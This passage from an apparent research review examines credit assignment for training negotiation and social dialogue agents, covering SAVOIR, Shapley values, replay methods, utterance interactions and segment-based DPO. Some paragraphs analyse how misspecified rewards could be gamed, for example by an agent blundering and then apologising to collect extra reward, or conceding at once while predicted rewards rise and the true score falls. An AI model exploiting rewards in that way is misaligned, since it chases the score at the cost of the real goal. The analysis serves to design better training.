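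Feng and colleagues tested the parts of their method on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner:

| Rewards | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Attributing model (the method of Yu and colleagues, rerun) | 6.68 |
| Simulations only | 6.89 |
| Shapley values only | 6.96 |
| Both (SAVOIR) | 7.18 |

The simulation-only version rewards each utterance with its value when all the others are removed. In the dresser sale, the rewards would be 2, 3 and 4.

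The version with only Shapley values, as described, uses the complete conversation's final score as v(S) for every set. Every set then has the same value, so no utterance adds anything and every Shapley value is zero. Rescaling would divide zero by zero. Feng and colleagues must have done something else, perhaps asking the judge to score each shortened transcript without continuing it. Until they say what they did, we can't conclude from the 6.96 that dividing credit by Shapley values is better than asking a language model to divide it.

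The comparison with the attributing model is weak too. Yu and colleagues report 7.17 for their method in this setting, almost the same as SAVOIR's 7.18. Feng and colleagues say they reran the method with its official code under the same hardware limits, but their other three pairs of results for it (goal score and overall average) match the original paper to the second decimal. One pair comes from the wrong row. For the full set of scenarios, they list a goal score of 7.80 when the agent talks to a copy of itself (self-play), which is the score Yu and colleagues report for the agent trained only to imitate. The agent trained with reinforcement learning scored 8.57 on the same scenarios with the imitating agent as its partner, higher than the 8.43 that SAVOIR reached in self-play.

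The two methods also weight the three dimensions differently. Yu and colleagues average them. When Feng and colleagues did the same, SAVOIR's score fell from 7.18 to 6.98, cutting its lead over the rerun from 0.50 to 0.30.

Differences of this size can arise by chance. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reran the method of Yu and colleagues on the hard scenarios with other partners, and the standard deviation between repeats was 0.28 to 0.51. By comparison, each of SAVOIR's two parts adds 0.21 to 0.28 on its own. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the partner, SAVOIR's lead shrank to 0.10 (6.64 against 6.54).

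A method called AMPO had reached 7.50 in this setting, above SAVOIR's 7.18, according to both Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who developed LHRL-VGR. Feng and colleagues discuss AMPO but leave it out of their table. The comparison is not quite fair to SAVOIR, because AMPO's agent writes out its reasoning before it speaks, over 640 tokens per utterance on average. Still, the result suggests that how an agent prepares its replies can matter as much as how training divides the credit.

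The trained agent scored 6.23 when the reward model learned from 2,000 annotated conversations and 7.18 when it learned from 7,500. This fits the idea that the credits are noisy but informative, since random errors tend to cancel out over more examples. Training on an attributing model's labels might well produce the same improvement, but Feng and colleagues varied the amount of data only for SAVOIR.

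### Which credit annotators found fairer

Feng and colleagues also asked five expert annotators to compare the two reward models' scores for individual utterances in the 14 hard scenarios. Asked which model gave higher scores to the utterances that truly contributed to the goal, the annotators chose SAVOIR in 67.1% of the comparisons and the model trained on an attributing model's weights in 15.7%, and were undecided in the rest. They also judged which model better recognised utterances that prepare a later success, choosing SAVOIR in 62.9% and the other model in 15.7%.

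These percentages are based on 70 judgments per question, one from each annotator for each scenario. Agreement between annotators was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A preference of about four to one is clear even in a study this small, and it is better evidence for SAVOIR than the goal scores.

The annotators' preference is evidence of what looks fair to people who read the transcript. They could not see what would have happened without an utterance either. They may also have preferred scores that differ more between utterances, which rescaling to the full range tends to produce. Testing the methods on planted utterances with known effects would show whether the preferred credits are also more accurate.

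The annotators also rated the agents' replies. On a five-point scale for strategic skill, SAVOIR's agent averaged 4.06, and the agent trained on the attributing model's weights averaged 3.41. Feng and colleagues give an example similar to the dresser sale, in which a seller admits that a dresser is missing a handle and immediately adds that the loose handle is included. They report that SAVOIR's reward model scores this utterance highly, while the comparison models often treat the mention of a defect as a bad sign. The high score is the right judgment here, but a few selected examples can't show how often a model scores such utterances correctly.

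### Other ways to remove or replace a message

Several recent methods remove or change single messages without computing Shapley values. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replace one of an assistant's messages with "Acknowledged", then replay the user's recorded messages while the assistant writes new answers. They applied this method, which they call Turn Surgery, to 237 conversations in which the user revealed a task bit by bit and the assistant did worse than when given the whole task at once.

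On average, replacing a message did not change the result in 57.6% of positions, improved it in 31.5% and made it worse in 10.8%. Nearly a third of the messages therefore had negative leave-one-out credit, partly because the conversations were chosen for their poor results. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result.

To separate these effects from the benefit of a second try, Li and colleagues reran 40 conversations by one model with and without the replacement. Replacing a message raised the score by 0.085 over an unedited rerun, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the edits had an effect of their own. But the effects were not very repeatable. Li and colleagues took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and repeated it twice more. Only 43 of the 60 effects stayed in the same category (better, worse or unchanged) all three times, even though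 the model was set to give its most probable answer.

Recorded messages work reasonably well in these conversations because the user is mostly giving a fixed list of requirements. But in a negotiation, the buyer's next message depends on what the seller has just said. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the effects they report exclude any change in the user's behaviour, which would often be the main effect in a sale.

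Removal can take much less computation for agents that search for answers. Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, replace one search and its results with a marker that something is missing, leave all later searches in place, and measure how much the model's probability for the correct answer falls. Nothing has to be rerun, and the model can process all the shortened versions in one batch. Across seven sets of questions, the agent trained this way answered 32.6% correctly, compared with 27.3% for one trained with IGPO, which uses only the immediate change in the answer's probability.

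That comparison supports the idea of judging an early step in light of what came later, although LOTAPO also differs from IGPO in how it filters its credits. The filter addresses the same problem as SAVOIR's rescaling. LOTAPO subtracts the average from its credits, which can make a harmful search look good if the others were worse. It therefore sets a credit to zero whenever the subtraction changes its sign. Feng and colleagues could adopt the same rule, but LOTAPO's way of measuring credit requires a known answer, which most social conversations lack.

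*Causal Agent Replay* redraws steps instead of deleting them. To find v(S), it holds the steps in S fixed and has the agent decide the others again. The agent's tools also return new results, so nothing from the environment is left over from the original run, which avoids SAVOIR's main problem. The method was tested on an artificial case where a failure required two wrong steps together. It estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. The estimates summed to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. This result is reassuring about the arithmetic, but a conversation partner is much harder to simulate than an artificial case with known rules.

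Another approach is to keep only the conversation before an utterance and try alternatives to that utterance. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), an overview of such methods, describes one called C3, which fixes the history up to one agent's decision, samples other messages the agent could have sent, and compares the outcomes. Every later reply is generated anew, so the partner never responds to an utterance that was removed. This comparison is also closer to what the policy has to learn in training, since a seller is usually choosing what to say and rarely whether to speak.

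Such comparisons require the partner to be the same person in every version. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) does the equivalent for its agents by restoring a saved copy of the environment, including everything the agent can't see. A developer could do this for a simulated buyer by writing down the budget, the car and the mood before the conversation starts. If the language model invents these details during the conversation, the developer has no saved details to restore.

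When the participants are people, researchers can only edit the transcript of what they said. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) first tried simulating the human participants from start to finish, but the resulting conversations differed from the real ones. The researchers then rewrote a single message by a real participant, kept everything before it unchanged, and looked at how the AI assistant's next reply changed. This isolates the effect on the next reply, but it can't show whether the new message would have changed the outcome.

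## When utterances depend on one another

One number per utterance is enough if each utterance adds a fixed amount to the score, but the amount often depends on what else the speaker says. In Feng and colleagues' worked example for SAVOIR, Mia's offer to finish her game in five minutes adds 2.5 points on its own but only 1.2 when added to her other three utterances. Her credit of 1.5 for the offer doesn't show this difference. Two utterances interact when the effect of one depends on whether the speaker made the other.

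Suppose the dresser's seller first offers free delivery and then payment in two instalments, and the sale scores 8. With neither offer, the buyer would have left and the score would have been 0. A buyer with no car and little money until payday would need both offers. For a buyer who could afford the dresser but not van hire as well, either offer would be enough.

| Measure | Both offers necessary | Either offer enough |
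|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out credit | 8 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Changes in the forecast | 0 and 8 | 8 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Interaction | +8 | −8 |

(The forecaster here doesn't expect the offer of instalments before the seller makes it.)

The two cases call for opposite advice, because dropping one offer loses the sale to the first buyer, who needs both, but not to the second, who needs only one. Yet each offer's Shapley value is 4 in both cases. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the items that produce it. With the first buyer, each offer adds nothing alone and gets half of a joint effect of 8. With the second, each adds 8 alone and loses half of an overlap of 8.

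Leave-one-out credit separates the cases, but it would also give two zeros if both offers had been useless. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a man dies after someone stabs and poisons him. Either alone would have killed him, so neither seems to have made a difference.

The last row of the table comes from a simple formula:

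interaction = v(both) − v(delivery only) − v(instalments only) + v(neither)

A positive result means the offers are worth more together than separately, and a negative one means they overlap. A result of zero doesn't prove they are independent. If half the buyers need both offers and half need only one, the average score is 0 with neither offer, 4 with one and 8 with both. The interaction is then zero, although the offers aren't independent for any buyer. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) makes the more general objection that the formula gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy.

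### The agent's other habits

For training, the value of one offer depends on how often the agent makes the other. If it offers instalments in a share p of its conversations, adding free delivery raises the expected score by 8p when both offers are necessary and by 8 × (1 − p) when either is enough:

| How often the agent offers instalments | Gain from free delivery, both necessary | Gain from free delivery, either enough |
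|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 0.8 |

The Shapley value of 4 is the average credit over all values of p from 0 to 1. It is right only for an agent that makes the other offer half the time.

Ratings from an attributing model have the same problem. Yu and colleagues' prompt allows two utterances to get the top rating of 3 if they are equally critical. Direct attribution would then give the offers 8 and 8 in both cases, scaled attribution would give them 4 and 4, and singular attribution would give everything to one of them. These rewards also stay fixed while the agent's behavior changes during training.

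### Groundwork, repetition, repair and concession

Ordinary conversations contain many such dependencies. The table shows plausible ratings for four patterns under the SOTOPIA rules, assuming all other utterances get a 0.

| Pattern | G | Ratings | Direct | Scaled | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the budget, later a proposal of instalments | 8 | 1, 3 | 2.67, 8 | 2, 6 | 0, 8 |
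| Three appeals to share a blanket | 8 | 1, 1, 3 | 2.67, 2.67, 8 | 1.6, 1.6, 4.8 | 0, 0, 8 |
| Demand for $320, then an apology and a fair price | 6 | 0, 3 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 or 6, 0 |
| Refusal to lower the price, then a small concession | 8 | 0, 3 | 0, 8 | 0, 8 | 0, 8 |

With groundwork, a reward model can learn when the later utterance is useful, because its input includes the conversation so far. It can predict a high reward for proposing instalments after the buyer has mentioned payday and a low one otherwise. But when the agent is deciding whether to ask about money, the proposal is still in the future, so only the question's own label can encourage asking. Singular attribution sets that label to zero, so an agent trained this way would use the buyer's information well but never ask for it. Direct and scaled attribution can both reward the question, provided that the attributing model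 identifies what it led to.

Repeated appeals are harder because the transcript often doesn't show how they worked. The friend with the blanket may have decided to share it after the first appeal, or may have given in only because there were three. None of the schemes can record which happened. Direct attribution rewards every further appeal, so the agent learns to keep asking. Scaled attribution divides one total among the appeals, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. Singular attribution credits the appeal that came just before the friend agreed, which can also teach the agent to keep asking.

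*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) treats an agent's searches up to the first useful result separately from later, redundant ones. Persuasion rarely has such a clear point at which further effort becomes redundant.

In the third pattern, suppose the sale would have scored 7 without the demand for $320, and 1 if the seller had made the demand and never apologised. The apology raises the score by 5 points. The demand lowers it by 6 points without the apology and by 1 point with it. Direct and scaled attribution reward the apology but don't penalise the demand, and singular attribution may even reward the demand. Comparing replies at a single moment still discourages blunders. But if training added up the direct rewards over a conversation, an agent could earn 6 extra points by making a blunder and then apologising for it.

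*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that an undivided score gives an error and its later repair the same credit. Here the demand and its repair would both get 6, but every utterance in a conversation without the demand would get 7, so comparing whole conversations still discourages the demand. Some methods for diagnosing failed runs, such as *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), deliberately drop errors that the agent later corrected. That makes sense when looking for the cause of a failure, but contribution weights built this way would leave out the one-point loss the demand caused.

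Training an agent to concede can remove the refusal that makes a concession work. Suppose the sale scores 4 if the seller lowers the price at once, because the buyer keeps haggling, and 3 if the seller never lowers it. Refusing first and then conceding a little scores 8, because the buyer then believes the price won't go any lower. Under the SOTOPIA rules, an utterance's score depends on the partner's response, so the refusal gets a 0 and the concession a 3. A reward model trained on such labels may predict high rewards for concessions in general. GRPO then compares refusing with conceding when the buyer first asks for a discount, and the agent learns to concede at once. Predicted rewards rise while the actual score falls from 8 to 4. Only a reward model trained on enough immediate concessions, with their poor results, could prevent this.

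### Later utterances answer earlier ones

The interaction formula requires scores for conversations that contain one utterance but not the other, and some of these conversations make no sense. For example, removing a demand but keeping the apology for it would puzzle the buyer.

More often, removing an utterance changes what the speaker says later. Without the budget question, the seller has no reason to propose instalments. Removing the question but keeping the proposal measures the question's direct effect, which may be close to zero. Rerunning the conversation without the question measures its total effect, including the effect of the proposal it made possible.

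Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that if an error also changed the world, correcting only the agent's record of it creates a combination that would not normally occur. An example is deleting an insult but keeping the buyer's cold replies.

The choice matters most when two utterances have an effect only in combination. *Causal Agent Replay* considers a failure that requires two wrong steps. If one step stays wrong, redrawing the other usually prevents the failure, so each step seems fully responsible and their effects add up to about twice the real total. If the other step is redrawn too, that step rarely goes wrong again, so the failure rarely occurs whether or not the step being tested is wrong, and each step seems irrelevant.

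Early mistakes also affect the quality of later work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of a series of bugs when each task began with a correct version of the program, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) observes that later work may also partly overwrite earlier work, so an early contribution can disappear from the result.

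### How the combinations grow

A conversation has far more combinations of utterances than utterances:

| Utterances by the agent | Pairs | Possible subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 80 | 3,160 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

A long SOTOPIA episode typically has ten utterances, and one speaker in a CANDOR video call typically has eighty. Ten utterances form 45 pairs, but an attributing model that reads the transcript once and writes ten ratings cannot record the pairwise effects separately. Even if it detects that two offers worked only together, it can express this only through a separate rating for each offer.

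A model may not be able to consider that many pairs in one reading. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), GPT-5 scored 44.0 out of 100 on questions that required it to use nearly every entry in a text of 131,000 tokens, but only 0.1 on questions about nearly every pair of entries, even though that text had only 32,000 tokens. Its score on pairs rose to 43.9 when it could write programs to search the text, and to between 58.0 and 76.0 when those programs could also pass parts of the text to other model calls. An attributing model could similarly list the likely pairs and examine each in a separate call.

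Length alone also makes such tasks harder. In *Oolong* (2025), a test that requires combining information from a whole text, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9 at 8,000 tokens to 62.4 at 128,000. Newer models probably do better on both tests. A SOTOPIA episode has only a few thousand tokens, so these results matter more for very long transcripts. In short ones, the bigger obstacle is that the prompt includes no question about pairs of utterances.

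### Crediting segments

One way to avoid dividing a joint effect is to give credit to a segment of several consecutive messages. *SDPO* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this in SOTOPIA. It built on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

They began with conversations in which their agent's goal score was below 7. GPT-4o picked an utterance that was important to the goal and could have been better. The agent then restarted the conversation five times from just before that utterance. If the best of the five new versions scored higher than the original, GPT-4o selected the segment that had made it better, starting with the replaced utterance. The program cut a segment of equal length from the original, and training compared the two:

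loss = −log σ(β × [sum of log(p ÷ p₀) in the better segment − the same sum in the worse segment])

Here p is the probability that the policy being trained gives to an utterance, p₀ is the utterance's probability before this training, and β sets the scale. The sums include only the agent's utterances. The segments must be equally long so that an unknown constant in the derivation cancels out. The comparison uses only the sums, so nobody has to decide how much each utterance contributed to the improvement.

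The resulting agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B, reached these goal scores:

| What training compared | All scenarios, GPT-4o as partner | Hard, self-play | Hard, GPT-4o as partner | Hard, GPT-4o-mini as partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 7.53 | 6.51 | 5.71 | 4.43 |
| Single utterances (DPO) | 7.80 | 6.69 | 6.37 | 5.18 |
| Whole conversations (ETO) | 8.02 | 6.40 | 6.47 | 5.20 |
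| Segments (SDPO) | 8.13 | 7.10 | 6.69 | 5.20 |

Segments did at least as well as single utterances and whole conversations in every column. The margins are small, though, and Kong and colleagues report one test of each agent.

They also varied the length of the segments. They count every message as a turn, so a segment of three turns contains two of the agent's utterances and the partner's reply between them. In self-play on all scenarios, segments with one agent utterance gave a goal score of 7.95, two gave 8.40 and three gave 8.34. Letting GPT-4o choose the length gave 8.56, but it chose two utterances for 89% of the 1,019 pairs. With GPT-4o as the partner, its choice of length improved on a fixed length of two utterances by only 0.03. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including a second utterance.

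According to Kong and colleagues, the second utterance matters because DPO made the better version of the first utterance more likely but hardly changed the probabilities of the utterances that followed, so the agent learned a new first utterance without learning how to follow it up. This is consistent with the utterances depending on one another, but training on two utterances also provides more material than training on one. A fairer test would train on the same two utterances separately, with a comparison for each, and check whether joint credit still does better.

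Choosing the best of five versions also favors lucky ones. If final scores have a standard deviation of 2, the best of five equally good versions will score about 2.3 points above their average, perhaps because the partner was more agreeable. The check on GPT-4o's choices was also limited. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 40 pairs and, on average, judged the selected segment correct in 25, wrong in 1.7 and ambiguous in the rest. They could usually tell that a choice was reasonable, but not whether it was the best.

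Segments help least when an utterance is far from the earlier one it depends on. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a language model select the shortest unbroken segment in which every turn is necessary, leaving out repeated activity that adds nothing. This works for two adjacent offers that are both necessary. But if five messages separate the budget question from the proposal to pay in instalments, the segment must either include unnecessary messages or leave out the question. *HISR* (2026) instead matches segments to the sub-goals of a task, which is easier in a task with clear stages than in a chat between friends.

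Using segments can also reduce the computation needed for Shapley values. Zhang describes SCAR, a method that computes them for segments of a model's reasoning. Grouping ten utterances into four segments would reduce the number of subsets from 1,024 to 16 and pairs from 45 to 6, but it would no longer be possible to tell from the credit which utterance within a segment mattered.

### Reporting the interactions

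Reporting the joint effects alongside the individual ones is more informative. With more than two utterances, the interaction of a pair depends on which others are present, so it has to be averaged. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula for the Shapley interaction index, which averages over all subsets of the other utterances. In the sale where the seller asks what the buyer needs (u1), offers free delivery (u2) and names a price of $180 (u3), the index is 1.5 for u2 and u3 and 0.5 for each of the other two pairs.

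These numbers don't add up to the 6 points that the three utterances added, even together with the individual Shapley values. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls this a critical caveat of the index. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) offers a version that does add up:

| Utterances | Effect |
|---|---|
| u1 alone | 0 |
| u2 alone | 1 |
| u3 alone | 2 |
| u1 and u2 together | 0.67 |
| u1 and u3 together | 0.67 |
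| u2 and u3 together | 1.67 |
| **Total** | **6** |

The opening question adds nothing by itself, so all of its Shapley credit of 0.67 came from its joint effects with other utterances. A seller should ask it only if they will follow up on the answer.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a precedent from robotics, calculates how information that a robot receives early in a task interacts with information it receives later.

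The main drawback of measuring interactions is that they are harder to estimate precisely, because each combines four average scores with their own errors. Suppose the scores of simulated conversations have a standard deviation of 2, and we want a standard error of 0.5. For a conversation with ten utterances, leave-one-out credit then takes 352 simulations, while measuring the interactions of all 45 pairs with the other eight utterances kept takes 3,584.

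Fewer simulations may be enough if only a few combinations matter. *SPEX* (2025) relies on this assumption to find interactions among about 1,000 parts of a text, where earlier methods could handle about 20. It hides different parts and measures how a language model's output changes. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), reaches similar accuracy with a tenth of the model calls, according to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), but the evidence comes from only a handful of datasets.

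Researchers could easily apply such a method to the judge that scores a transcript, but it would find the combinations of utterances that affect the judge's score, which may differ from the combinations that persuaded the buyer.

### Keeping the score undivided

When utterances depend strongly on one another, it may be better not to divide the score at all. Training can instead compare whole conversations that start from the same task, without working out whether the offer of delivery or the offer of instalments made the sale. If the sale requires both offers, conversations with both score higher, and the agent learns to make both. If either offer is enough, the benefit of adding the second disappears as the agent comes to make the first routinely.

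Crediting every utterance with the undivided outcome is noisy, and it also slows learning when a useful combination of utterances is rare. If the agent makes each of two necessary offers in 10% of its conversations, independently of each other, both will appear in only 1%. A group of eight conversations then has about an 8% chance of containing a successful one. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* proposes a compromise that adds credit based on how the user reacts to credit from the undivided outcome. The outcome can then reward combinations that the user's immediate reactions don't reflect.

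### Whether models can recognise joint effects

No published test appears to measure whether language models can detect joint effects in dialogue transcripts. Most research on failed agent runs, including *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), still looks for a single step that caused the failure.

*DCFA* (2026) allows for several errors jointly causing a failure, but names only the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. If success requires correcting two errors and fixing either one alone achieves nothing, the two errors tie under this definition. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several steps as causes, but a list of steps doesn't show whether they acted together or separately. *HPFA* (2026) notes that existing methods don't explicitly model complex dependencies among steps.

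A test for dialogue could plant pairs of utterances instead of single ones. The seller would make the same two offers, in the same words, to three kinds of simulated buyer. The first needs both offers, the second needs only one, and for the third each offer independently adds 4 points to the score. All three sales score 8, so a model can tell the cases apart only from what the buyers reveal about their car and money.

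For each case, researchers would run the scripted conversation with both offers, with each offer alone and with neither. With 100 runs of each version and a standard deviation of 2 points, they could measure the interaction to within about 0.8 points, with 95% confidence. That is precise enough to distinguish interactions of +8, 0 and −8 and to detect much weaker ones.

The model would read only the full conversation and predict the scores of the other three versions. Researchers could then calculate the interaction implied by its predictions. A harder test would place the two offers among eight other utterances and ask which pair interacts. A random guess would have a 1 in 45 chance of being right. Some transcripts should contain no interacting pair, to detect models that always name one. The distance between the two offers should also vary, since it is easier to recognise that one offer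 prepares for another when the second comes in the next message.
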